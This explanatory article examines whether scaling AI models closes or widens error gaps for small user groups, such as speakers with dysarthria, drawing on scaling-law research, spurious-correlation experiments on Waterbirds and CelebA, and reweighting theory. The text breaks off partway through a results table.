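# Does scaling AI models close or widen performance gaps for small groups of users?

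## What a performance gap is and how scale could change it

A performance gap is a difference in how well one AI system works for two groups of people. A speech recognizer may transcribe a newsreader almost perfectly but get one word in three wrong for someone who has had a stroke. A language model may predict American English better than Nigerian English. Developers have improved such systems largely by making them bigger, and average error has fallen as the systems have grown. But the average doesn't show whether error for a small group also falls, or how fast.

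### Averages, worst groups and two kinds of gap

A group, or subpopulation, is a set of users or examples that share a trait, such as a dialect or a speech disorder, and whose results can be measured separately. Suppose 1% of a system's users belong to such a group and the system gets half of their requests wrong. Those errors add 1% of 50%, or half a percentage point, to the average error. If everyone else sees an error of 5%, the overall figure is 5.45%. Eliminating the small group's errors would lower that figure to 4.95%, while failing the group on every request would raise it to 5.95%. Either change is easy to miss among the ordinary differences between releases. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) argue in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that research on model size in general has this problem, because pooled test sets give clean trend lines but hide disparities between groups.

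The obvious remedy is to score each group separately and report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. (Worst-group error is 100% minus this figure.) In the example, worst-group accuracy is 50%, while average accuracy is about 95%. However, someone must first identify the group and label its members, and measurements for small groups are noisy. With 50 test examples and a true error of 50%, chance alone typically moves the measured error by about seven percentage points.

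To say whether a gap is closing, one also has to choose how to measure it. The absolute gap is the difference between two groups' error rates, in percentage points. The relative gap is the ratio of those error rates. They can move in opposite directions, as in this invented case:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Error for typical speakers | 10% | 2% |
| Error for speakers with dysarthria | 40% | 16% |
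| Absolute gap | 30 points | 14 points |
| Relative gap | 4 | 8 |

Both groups are better off with the larger model. The absolute gap has more than halved while the relative gap has doubled, and both measures reflect real effects. In absolute terms, someone with dysarthria who dictates a hundred-word message now has about 24 fewer mistakes to fix. But errors fell by four fifths for typical speakers and only three fifths for speakers with dysarthria, so the proportional improvement was larger for the group that already had the better service.

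Held and colleagues use the ratio because it does not depend on the overall level of error, and because a small absolute difference between large models can turn into a large difference in what people can do with them. However, a ratio can be large even when both errors are tiny. Error rates of 0.1% and 0.8% also have a ratio of one to eight, but few users would notice the difference. The ratio in the table falls from 1.5 to about 1.17 if it is calculated from accuracies instead of errors.

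### Four things that people call scaling

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the amount of training data, or compute, the total arithmetic used in training. Researchers measure data in hours for speech and in tokens (words or pieces of words) for text. Compute grows roughly with parameters multiplied by data, so a tenfold increase in compute might go toward a larger model, longer training, or some of each.

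The fourth meaning, a newer product generation, is the loosest and the most common in the press. When a company replaces one flagship model with the next, it usually changes the size, data, filtering and later training together. If the company also bought recordings from people with speech disorders that year, the gap for those users may shrink for reasons unrelated to size. Outsiders often cannot separate these effects. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual evaluation of 24 models, leaves frontier systems out of its analysis of size because their parameter counts are not public.

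How a model is trained matters as much as its size. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions miss. The usual method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all training examples. That average is the sum of each group's own average loss multiplied by its share of the examples, so a group with 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight. Cutting the loss of the other 99% by 0.01 lowers the average as much as cutting the small group's loss by 0.99. This weighting harms the small group only when the model can't do both.

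Most current systems train in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, on a broad collection of data such as web text or many thousands of hours of audio. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. A group that makes up a ten-thousandth of the pretraining data can make up all of the fine-tuning data, so it gets all the weight in that stage even though the method is still ERM. Researchers call a model "frozen" when they test it without fine-tuning.

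The effect of scale on error is regular enough that researchers fit curves to it and call them scaling laws. The basic form, as Held and colleagues write it, is a power law:

E(F) = αF^(−β)

Here E is the error and F is the kind of scale being varied (parameters, tokens or compute). The constant α sets the initial level of error, and β sets how fast error falls as scale increases. A tenfold increase in scale removes about a fifth of the error when β = 0.1 and half when β = 0.3. Each group can have its own α and β. If a small group has the smaller β, its relative gap keeps growing even while its error falls. If both groups have the same β, the ratio of their errors stays constant, but the absolute gap shrinks because both errors are shrinking. A falling absolute gap is therefore weak evidence that scale favors the small group. These curves are fitted to a limited range of models and may not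 hold outside it.

### Word error rate and dysarthria

The usual measure of error in speech recognition is the word error rate (WER). A scorer lines up the system's transcript with the correct one, counts the wrong, missing and added words, and divides the total by the number of words the person spoke. Suppose someone says "please turn off the light in the kitchen" and the system writes "turn on the light in the kitchen now". The system has dropped "please", replaced "off" with "on" and added "now", which makes three errors over eight words, a WER of 37.5%. All three errors count the same, although only replacing "off" with "on" reverses the request.

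WER can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. If a person says "stop" and the system writes "just a top", there are three errors for one spoken word, or 300%. Some researchers cap the score. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) limit each recording's WER to 100%. They also score each transcript against two reference versions and keep the lower error. Both choices are reasonable, but they lower the reported WER, and capping has the most effect for speakers with the worst results. A WER from one study may therefore not be comparable with a WER from another.

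Dysarthria is speech made harder to understand by a neurological condition that affects control of the speech muscles. *Dysarthria in Adults*, from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), describes it as a group of disorders that can disturb breathing, voice, articulation, resonance, and the rhythm and melody of speech. Dysarthria itself does not impair a person's grasp of language, though the illness that causes it may.

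Dysarthria sounds different depending on its cause. Speech may be slow or come in short rushes, it may be too quiet or change loudness suddenly, and it may have blurred consonants, a strained voice or too much air through the nose. Its severity ranges from barely noticeable to speech that strangers cannot follow. Two people with dysarthria may each sound more like a typical speaker than like the other, so a speech recognizer that handles one person's speech well may not handle the other's.

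The causes include stroke, brain injury, cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). ASHA gives these estimates of how many adults with each condition have dysarthria:

| Condition | Share with dysarthria |
|---|---|
| Huntington's disease | 78–93% |
| Parkinson's disease | 44–88% |
| Traumatic brain injury, early stages | 30–86% |
| Stroke, acute stage | 22–58% |
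| Multiple sclerosis, at some point in the disease | 40–51% |

The ranges are wide, and some of these people recover. *Stroke-associated dysarthria* cites British figures in which about half of patients had the disorder just after a stroke and 27% still had it over the following six months.

Nobody seems to have a firm count of how many people in the whole population have dysarthria. Britain's Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists knew of none when it published its *Resource Manual for Commissioning and Planning Services for SLCN* (2009). According to the manual, cerebral palsy affects two to three people in a thousand, and 40–50% of them have dysarthria. That means roughly one person in a thousand has dysarthria from cerebral palsy alone, which is close to the one child in a thousand that *Treatment approaches to Motor Speech Disorders* gives for childhood dysarthria. Stroke and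 Parkinson's disease add many older adults. This is a large number of people, but they make up a very small share of any speech dataset that didn't deliberately include them.

### Why scale might close gaps, and why it might widen them

Scale could narrow performance gaps because small groups share much of their language with everyone else. A woman with dysarthria who asks about tomorrow's weather uses the same vocabulary and grammar as other speakers. If a model has learned from millions of those speakers which words tend to follow "what's the", that knowledge can help it identify a word even when a consonant is blurred. Most of Nigerian English is likewise shared with other varieties of English. On this view, a larger model that learns the common structure better should also perform better for people whose speech or writing is rare in its training data.

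Larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn the same thing. If a small model needs ten thousand recordings of an accent and a large one needs a thousand, then switching to the large one helps speakers whose accent has only a few thousand recordings, but not the majority, whose accent already had enough for the small model.

Some experiments support the idea that size especially helps models learn rare material. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and added two artificial tasks at controlled rates. At the lowest rate, an example appeared about once in ten batches (the sets of examples a model processes before each update). Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. In small models, updates from common text overwrote what the model had learned from one rare example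 before the next appeared. Once larger models had learned the common text, it produced only weak updates, so some of what they had learned from a rare example survived until the next one.

Factual knowledge follows a similar pattern. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Some topics had millions of published works and others had fewer than 50. For the 16 models in the main analysis, parameter count and the amount of published work on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in reference quality, and more of one could make up for less of the other.

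The pessimistic expectation is that models will use most of their capacity on groups with more data. A model of limited size cannot store everything, and ERM favors storing what lowers average loss the most. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compare this to packing a knapsack. They mixed invented biographies into web text and found that models memorized almost none of them below a certain model size, or below a certain share of biographies in the mix. Above the threshold, models memorized most of them. More training did little to help a model with 70 million parameters, which had still memorized almost none after about 3,000 exposures to each biography. A group below such a threshold would gain nothing from a moderately larger model, while other groups would benefit.

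Huang and colleagues give an exact rule for this competition in a simplified model. Each task has features worth learning, and a feature's value is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance within the task. A model with room for N features keeps the N most valuable. In an invented example, one group's task makes up 99% of the data and another's makes up 1%, and the importance of successive features falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on for both. The small group's best feature is worth 0.01. The large group's ninth feature is worth 0.99/81, or about 0.012, and its tenth is worth 0.0099. A model therefore needs room for ten features before it keeps any of the small group's.

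| Features the model can hold | Error left, large group | Error left, small group | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 100% | 61 points | 2.6 |
| 9 | 6% | 100% | 94 points | 16 |
| 10 | 6% | 39% | 33 points | 6 |

Going from one feature to nine widens the gap on either measure, and adding the tenth narrows it sharply. Someone who tested only the first two models would conclude that scale hurts small groups, while someone who tested only the last two would conclude that it helps them. The S-shaped curve that Smith and colleagues fitted also allows a gap to widen and then narrow. Extra parameters do little for a topic at the bottom of the curve, a lot in the middle, and little again near the top. The gap between a common topic and a rare one therefore grows while the common topic is climbing and the rare one is still at the bottom, then shrinks once the common topic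 levels off and the rare one starts to climb.

The effect of scale depends largely on how separate the groups are. The simplified model gives the two tasks no features in common, and an invented biography has little to do with the web text around it, so both set-ups leave almost no room for the sharing that the hopeful expectation relies on. By contrast, dialects and disordered speech overlap heavily with the majority's speech, so the capacity a model devotes to the majority partly serves them too. Making a rare task more frequent in the training data can also get a model past a threshold, and Huang and colleagues suggest this may be more efficient than making the model larger.

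## Image classifiers that got worse on small groups as they grew

The best-known evidence that increasing a model's size can harm a small group comes from image classifiers. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers of increasing size on two datasets and measured each group's error separately. As the models grew, average error fell, but error on the worst-served group rose, on one dataset from about 25% to more than 60%.

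The small groups in these experiments consist of exceptions to a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the right answer for most training examples but not for a small group. If nearly every photograph of a gull has water behind it, a classifier can score well by checking for water, but it will then misclassify a gull in a forest.

An overparameterized model is large enough to fit every training example without error, including those exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues compared models too small to do this with models far larger than necessary.

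### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lakes) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

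CelebA is an existing collection of celebrity faces, and nobody altered the pictures. The same 2019 paper made it a test of spurious correlations by using hair color (blond or not) as the answer and gender as the misleading attribute. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the number of training images in each group, from which the shares follow:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
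| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44% |
| | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41% |
| | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14% |
| | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |

In CelebA, gender predicts whether someone is blond much better for men than for women. About 98% of the men are not blond, compared with three quarters of the women. Blond men are the only group for which gender badly misleads a classifier.

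The test sets are small but large enough to measure the effects at issue. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men. If the true error rate for that group is 25%, the measured rate will typically be off by about three percentage points by chance. The Waterbirds test set has half of each bird type on each background, which gives 642 waterbirds on land.

### Why the experiment weighted the groups

With ordinary training (ERM), the worst group had high error at every model size. On CelebA, its error stayed above 50% at every network width, while the average error fell to 4.6%. On Waterbirds, its error was about 44%, compared with an average of 4.2% for the best large model. Larger models lowered the average error but barely helped the small group, whose error was already so high that it had little room to rise.

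To see whether size could do harm, Sagawa and colleagues needed a training method that served the small groups well in at least some models. They used reweighting, which makes errors on rare groups count more in the training loss:

reweighted loss = average over training examples of (1/p_g) × ℓ

Here ℓ is the model's loss on one example, and p_g is the share of training examples in that example's group g. Dividing by p_g gives all four groups equal weight in the total. In Waterbirds, one picture of a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as one picture of a landbird on land. The method needs group labels during training but not afterward.

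On CelebA, the researchers trained a ten-layer convolutional network (a standard type of image model) and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each picture through a fixed, already trained network, multiplied the resulting features by a random matrix to get between 1 and 10,000 new features, and trained only a final linear classifier on those. The size of the Waterbirds model is the number of random features.

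| Dataset | Best small model, worst-group training error | Same model, worst-group test error | Models with no training error, worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 12.4% | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The best small model on CelebA was the narrowest one tested, and the best on Waterbirds had 90 random features. Both still made mistakes on their training data. The large models made none, even on the rarest groups, yet a large CelebA network misclassified more than half of new pictures of blond men. Average test error fell as models grew on both datasets.

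These results support the claim that reweighting worked in small models and stopped working in large ones, which is narrower than the claim that large models are worse for minorities. On Waterbirds, the best large reweighted model did about as well on the small group as it would have with ERM. A developer who never reweighted would have seen the small group do badly at every model size, rather than get worse as models grew.

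### How a large model comes to rely on the background

Unlike the models in the previous section, which did poorly on small groups because they had too little capacity, the image classifiers here began to do worse on those groups once they had more capacity than they needed.

In a simplified version of Waterbirds, suppose a model can follow one of two rules. With the background rule, it labels every bird on water a waterbird, which is right for 95% of the 4,795 training pictures and wrong for 240. With the bird rule, it uses the beak, feet and plumage. Birds can be hard to tell apart, so assume this rule is right for 90% of pictures in every group and wrong for about 480 in all.

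A small model can't correct the errors of the rule it learns. Under reweighting, the background rule has a weighted error of 50%, because it gets two of the four groups completely wrong, while the bird rule has a weighted error of 10%. Training therefore leads the model to the bird rule, and it does reasonably well on every group.

A large model can follow either rule and memorize the exceptions by using details specific to each picture. Both options then have zero training error, and multiplying zero by 62 leaves it at zero, so the weights no longer favor the bird rule. The outcome depends instead on the model's inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Sagawa and colleagues hypothesize that this bias favors memorizing as few examples as possible. The background rule requires memorizing 240 pictures and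 the bird rule 480, so training would end with the background rule. The memorized details don't help with a new picture of a gull in a forest, so the model relies on the background and calls it a landbird.

The large model is big enough to follow the bird rule and memorize the 480 examples that the rule doesn't fit. This would work well both on average and for the small groups, but training doesn't lead the model to do it.

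### The simulation

To test this account, Sagawa and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 3,000 points in which they could control everything. Each point has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either +1 or −1. The two agree for 2,700 points (the majority, 90%) and disagree for the other 300. A model sees neither directly. It sees 100 "core" numbers scattered around y and 100 "spurious" numbers scattered around a:

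core numbers ~ N(y, σ²_core), with σ²_core = 100

spurious numbers ~ N(a, σ²_spu), with σ²_spu = 1

The core numbers are much noisier than the spurious ones. Averaging all 100 core numbers still gives the wrong sign for about 16% of points, while the average of the spurious numbers almost never gets the spurious attribute *a* wrong. A model that relies on the core numbers would have to memorize roughly 480 points, while one that relies on the spurious numbers would have to memorize only the 300 in the minority. A real classifier can mix the two, so this count is only a guide, but the results agree with it. The best worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the data. In very large models, worst-group error leveled off at around 55%.

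Two quantities control the effect. The majority fraction is the share of training points for which y and a agree. The spurious-core information ratio, σ²_core/σ²_spu, measures how informative the spurious numbers are compared with the core ones, and equals 100 in the main simulation.

Raising either the group imbalance or the information ratio made model size more harmful to the worst group, but the harm appeared only when both were high enough. With perfectly balanced groups, large models had lower worst-group error than every small one. This fits the memorization account, because a model that relied on the spurious numbers would have to memorize half of a balanced dataset. Small models beat large ones on the worst group only when the information ratio was at least 1. When the researchers replaced the spurious numbers with pure noise, a large model again did best on the worst group. Average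 error fell with size in all of these settings.

### The theory behind it

Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear classifiers. Each data point now has one core feature, one spurious feature and N features of random noise, which the classifier can use to memorize the point. When N is very large, the noise vectors of any two points are almost at right angles, so the classifier can put weight on one point's noise to correct its answer for that point without affecting its answer for any other.

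With N much larger than the number of training points n, infinitely many classifiers fit the data perfectly. Logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear classifier, then approaches the max-margin classifier, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. Up to a scaling factor, this is the weight vector w that solves

minimize ‖w‖² subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training point

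Each memorized point adds to the length of w, so finding the shortest w means memorizing little. The proof compares the two extreme strategies. Write n_min for the number of minority points, σ² for the total variance of the noise features and c₁, c₂, c₃ for constants:

- Some classifier that ignores the core feature has ‖w‖² ≤ c₁ + c₂·n_min/σ².
- Every classifier that ignores the spurious feature has ‖w‖² ≥ c₃·n/σ².

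The first grows with the size of the minority and the second with the size of the whole dataset. If the minority is a small enough share of the data, the classifier that uses the spurious feature is shorter. The full proof extends the argument to classifiers that mix the two features.

The formal theorem assumes extreme conditions. The majority must make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 points and the minority must have at least 100 points, so the dataset must exceed 200,000 points. The spurious feature must be almost free of noise, and the core feature fairly noisy. Under these conditions, a sufficiently overparameterized classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. In a comparable case with no noise features and unlimited data, the reweighted classifier's worst-group error stays below one quarter. The theorem shows that the mechanism can operate, but the evidence that it matters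 when the majority is 90% or 95% of the data is experimental.

The theory may also not fully apply to the photographs, because both the simulation and the proof assume that models rely on the spurious feature because it is less noisy. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that models might rely less on real core features for another reason, such as their complexity. For example, a bird's shape could be perfectly reliable and still be harder to learn than a patch of blue.

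### Throwing away most of the data

If large models rely on the background because the bird rule leaves too many majority pictures to memorize, then removing majority pictures should help. Sagawa and colleagues tried this by discarding images at random until every group was the same size as the smallest, then training on the remaining images with ordinary ERM. This left 3.4% of CelebA and 224 Waterbirds pictures, 56 per group.

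| CelebA | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, all data, reweighted | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large model, 3.4% of the data | 11.1% | 15.1% |

With the reduced data, increasing model size lowered both average and worst-group error. The large model outperformed the best reweighted one despite being trained on a thirtieth as many faces. But discarding data made results worse for the majority. Average error on CelebA more than doubled from the 4.6% of a large network trained on all the data with ERM. Sagawa and colleagues saw a tension between using large models and using all the data, because doing both helped lower average error but seemed to prevent low worst-group error.

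Training on less data can make a classifier better for some groups. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, explain this through the extremes of a sample. In one dimension, a max-margin boundary lies halfway between the closest points of the two classes, and larger samples tend to include points farther from their class's center. The most extreme of 10,000 draws from a bell curve typically lies about 3.9 standard deviations from the center, while the most extreme of 100 draws lies about 2.5 out. A class with 10,000 examples therefore pushes the boundary about 0.7 standard deviations toward a class with 100. Cutting both to 100 moves it back to the middle. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for small groups within balanced classes. Throwing data away makes no difference if the values have a hard limit, as in a uniform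 distribution, because both samples then extend about equally far.

### Why weights stop mattering

Researchers had already questioned reweighting before the experiments on birds and faces. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 pictures of each, and made one animal count up to 256 times as much as the other. (Importance weighting is the general name for multiplying the loss of some examples.) Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many pictures a network labeled as dogs, but the effect faded after many epochs, or passes through the data. Networks trained with very different importance weights agreed with one another about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

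Byrd and Lipton found the same with BERT, an early language model, which they fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases. The effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four, so the weights still have some effect when they stop. By contrast, removing examples of one animal had a lasting effect on the image classifiers' answers, and weighting the loss did not undo it.

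Giving a picture a weight of 62 is the same as putting 62 copies of it in the dataset. A linear classifier's max-margin boundary depends on where the points are, not on how many are in the same place, so the copies don't move it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of what Byrd and Lipton had observed.

Weights that change during training have the same problem. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that a broad family of such methods ends up close to ERM in overparameterized linear models and very wide neural networks. The family includes group DRO, which trains for the worst-served group and is covered below. For a linear model with squared error, every training step adds some combination of the training examples to the model's parameters.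 If the examples are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable by such steps fits them all, so training that fits them all ends at the same parameters whatever the weights. In the paper's demonstration on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. *Contextures* (2025) restates the result for overparameterized models.

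Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the loss function rather than model size. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the penalty on a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially as the model's score for the right answer grows. Raising the score by about 4 offsets an importance weight of 62, and because scores keep growing throughout training, a fixed difference of 4 eventually becomes negligible. Wang and colleagues replaced the exponential tail with one that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/z, where z is the score. Offsetting a weight of 62 then takes a score 62 times as high, so the weights keep their influence.

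They proved that this works for a linear classifier when one class outnumbers the other by a factor of τ, but the weight must be near τ³. A ten-to-one imbalance therefore needs a weight of about 1,000, not 10. In their experiments with neural networks that fit all the training data, including some on a 2% sample of CelebA, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. This is consistent with Zhai and colleagues, who name new loss functions as one possible solution.

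A simpler remedy is regularization, which penalizes large parameters to keep the model from fitting the training data perfectly. When Sagawa and colleagues made the penalty a thousand times stronger on CelebA, large reweighted models did much better on the worst group, though the best result still came from a small model. On Waterbirds, with strong regularization, larger models even seemed to do better than smaller ones. So the harm they measured from size in 2020 depended heavily on training until the models made no training errors.

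### What later theory adds about ordinary training

Most of this work concerns reweighted models, but most real systems use empirical risk minimization (ERM). Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyzed ERM for linear regression. They measure spurious correlation by how far the model's output still follows the original label, such as "boat", when the boat in a picture of blue water is replaced with an unrelated object, such as a truck. The correlation is zero if the model ignores the background.

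Bombari and Mondelli found that when there is enough data for a unique best fit, unregularized regression learns no spurious correlation on average, but adding a regularization penalty introduces one. The penalty that gives the lowest test error lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the background. If the test pictures have the same mix of backgrounds as the training pictures, the background helps prediction, so a model tuned for average error will use it. Bombari and Mondelli also show that an overparameterized random-features model, the same type that Sagawa and colleagues used for Waterbirds, behaves like a regularized linear model. The size of the random-features model affects how strong this built-in regularization is.

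Regularization can help or hurt small groups, depending on what the model minimizes. With reweighting, a penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit lets the group weights matter again, but with ERM, a model that can't fit every example fails on the rare ones first. In the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds, a strong penalty cut an ERM network's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%.

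Other recent results are broadly similar. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) finds that, in a related family of regression models, some differences in error between groups persist as parameters are added. It also finds that a best penalty or stopping time may exist for limiting how far a model amplifies bias. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, favors a shortcut in a small artificial problem.

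### How far this is from a rare group of users

A gull looks the same in front of a forest as in front of the sea, so whatever a model learns about gulls from the 1,057 pictures of waterbirds on water also applies to the 56 on land, provided it relies on the bird and not the background. The model doesn't have to learn anything specific to the small group, which is why 224 pictures could be enough to train the final classifier.

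The problem is different for speakers with dysarthria because their speech itself differs from the majority's. A recognizer that uses the right features of typical speech may still misidentify a blurred consonant. This somewhat resembles a spurious correlation, since a sound that means "d" from most speakers may be intended as "t" by a speaker with dysarthria. But no simple rule works equally well for both groups, so a smaller model could not learn one. Discarding recordings of typical speakers would also remove examples of the vocabulary and grammar that both groups share.

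The simulation suggests that larger models do better on the worst group when there is no misleading cue. But imbalance alone can still do damage. The theorem by Wang and colleagues shows that, even without a misleading background, a max-margin classifier almost ignores the rarer class when the imbalance is severe. That theorem is about a rare answer ("dog" instead of "cat"), though, whereas people with dysarthria mostly say the same words as everyone else.

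Some user groups do fit the 2020 pattern. For example, a phone system might learn to flag drunk callers from recordings in which nearly everyone with slurred speech had been drinking. Sober callers with dysarthria would be like the waterbirds on land, and a larger model could well memorize the few in its training data but still flag the others.

These classifiers were also trained differently from large language models, which limits the comparison. They were trained repeatedly on the same few thousand or hundred thousand labeled pictures until they classified all of them correctly. A large language model typically sees most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, and its loss never comes near zero, because nobody can predict every next word. Later experiments with pretrained image and text models often found that larger models did better on the worst-performing group. Fine-tuning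 on a small dataset is closer to the 2020 experiments, since a large model can fit a few hundred recordings perfectly after enough passes. A developer who tries to protect a rare group during fine-tuning by giving its examples more weight would have reason to stop before the model fits the data perfectly.

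## Pretrained models that got better on small groups as they grew

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, and they often don't know which group each training example belongs to, so they can't reweight groups as Sagawa and colleagues did. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested how model size affects performance on the worst-served group when group labels are missing, using ordinary training (ERM) throughout. Larger models did no worse on that group in their experiments, and some pretrained ones did much better.

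### Ordinary training at many sizes

Pham and colleagues varied the depth (number of layers) and width of several standard image networks and of the language model BERT. They trained each network from either pretrained or random parameters until its error settled. The image tasks were Waterbirds, CelebA hair color, and a second CelebA task in which earrings are a misleading clue to whether someone is wearing lipstick.

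The language task was MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "no" and "never" in the second sentence usually signal a contradiction. In the smallest group, the second sentence contains such a word but the first sentence implies it, as in "She sold the house" followed by "She no longer owns the house". This group makes up 0.7% of the training data.

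| Task | Worst-group error as pretrained models grow | Worst-group error as models trained from scratch grow |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Falls | Flat |
| CelebA, hair color | Flat | Flat |
| CelebA, lipstick | Flat | Flat |
| MultiNLI | Falls | Flat |

On Waterbirds, going from an 18-layer to a 152-layer pretrained network (ResNet-18 to ResNet-152) cut worst-group error by about 18.39%. The paper does not specify whether this is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. If the error started at 60%, it would fall to about 49% if the reduction is relative, or 42% if it is in percentage points. Either way, a large error remained. Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of only 39.5% for standard training (ERM), compared with 84.6% for group DRO, which needs group labels.

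Pham and colleagues left the role of pretraining to future work, but the memorization account from the previous section suggests an explanation. In that section's invented example, the bird rule left 480 pictures to memorize and the background rule left 240. If better pretrained features made the bird rule right for 97% of pictures instead of 90%, it would leave only about 144. That is fewer than the background rule leaves, which would favor the bird rule in a large model.

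An experiment with cats and dogs supports the idea that pretrained features matter. In *A²* (2026), every cat in the training set was indoors and every dog outdoors, and the test set reversed this. The background always matched the label in training, so any ability to classify the animals without relying on it had to come largely from pretraining. With features from DINOv2, a family of pretrained image models, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% at 21 million parameters to 68.2% at 86 million and 79.2% at 300 million, before falling to 76.8% at 1.1 billion.

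### Balancing classes when groups are unknown

A class is an answer, such as "blond", while a group combines an answer with another attribute, such as "blond man". Every labeled training set includes the answers, so developers can balance the classes without knowing the groups. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) showed that how developers balance the classes can determine whether a larger model does better on its worst-performing group.

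The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CivilComments, a model must label online comments as toxic or not, and the misleading clue is a mention of gender, race, religion or LGBT identity. In the training set, 16% of comments with such a mention are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. A model that relies on this clue may label a harmless comment toxic because its author mentions being Muslim or gay.

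The larger class outnumbers the smaller by 3.31 to 1 in Waterbirds, 5.71 to 1 in CelebA and 7.85 to 1 in CivilComments. MultiNLI's three classes are already equal. LaBonte and colleagues compared three ways of correcting the imbalance:

- **Subsetting** discards random examples from the larger class until both classes are the same size.
- **Upsampling** keeps all the data but draws examples of the rarer class more often, so that each batch is balanced on average.
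- **Upweighting** is reweighting by class instead of by group, so an error on a blond person in CelebA counts 5.71 times as much.

Subsetting works well or badly depending on where the small groups are. The group counts show what happens to them:

| Small group | Examples before | Share before | Examples after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men (CelebA) | 1,387 | 0.9% | 1,387 | 2.9% |
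| Landbirds on water (Waterbirds) | 184 | 3.8% | about 56 | 2.5% |

Subsetting, which discards examples from the larger class, improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA and reduced it on Waterbirds. In CelebA, blond men belong to the smaller class, so subsetting keeps all of them and their share of the data triples. In Waterbirds, landbirds on water are a small group within the larger class, so subsetting discards most of them.

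Upsampling and upweighting keep every example, but on CelebA and CivilComments they raised worst-group accuracy only at first. With long training, it collapsed and ended up no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the models overfit to the small group within the smaller class. Over their 20 epochs of training on CelebA, a model with upsampling sees each blond person about 67 times and each non-blond person about 12 times. It can memorize the 1,387 blond men instead of learning to recognize blond hair on men. The collapse also fits the earlier evidence that weights lose their influence once a model fits its training data. Stopping training early, at the right moment, appears to prevent the collapse.

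LaBonte and colleagues also proposed a mixture of subsetting and upsampling. A developer first discards part of the larger class, for example until it outnumbers the smaller one by 3 to 1, and then upsamples the smaller class to make up the difference. The model sees more of the larger class's data than under subsetting and repeats the smaller class's examples less than under upsampling. The mixture worked best on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Developers could usually pick the right method without group labels, because choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst *class* led to the same choice on all three imbalanced datasets.

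### What balance does to the effect of size

To test the effect of size, LaBonte and colleagues used six sizes of the image model ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 million to 88 million parameters, and five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 million to about 109 million. The accuracies below are for the largest size of each model, and the last column describes the trend across sizes.

| Dataset | Best balancing method | Worst-group accuracy | Effect of size with suitable balancing |
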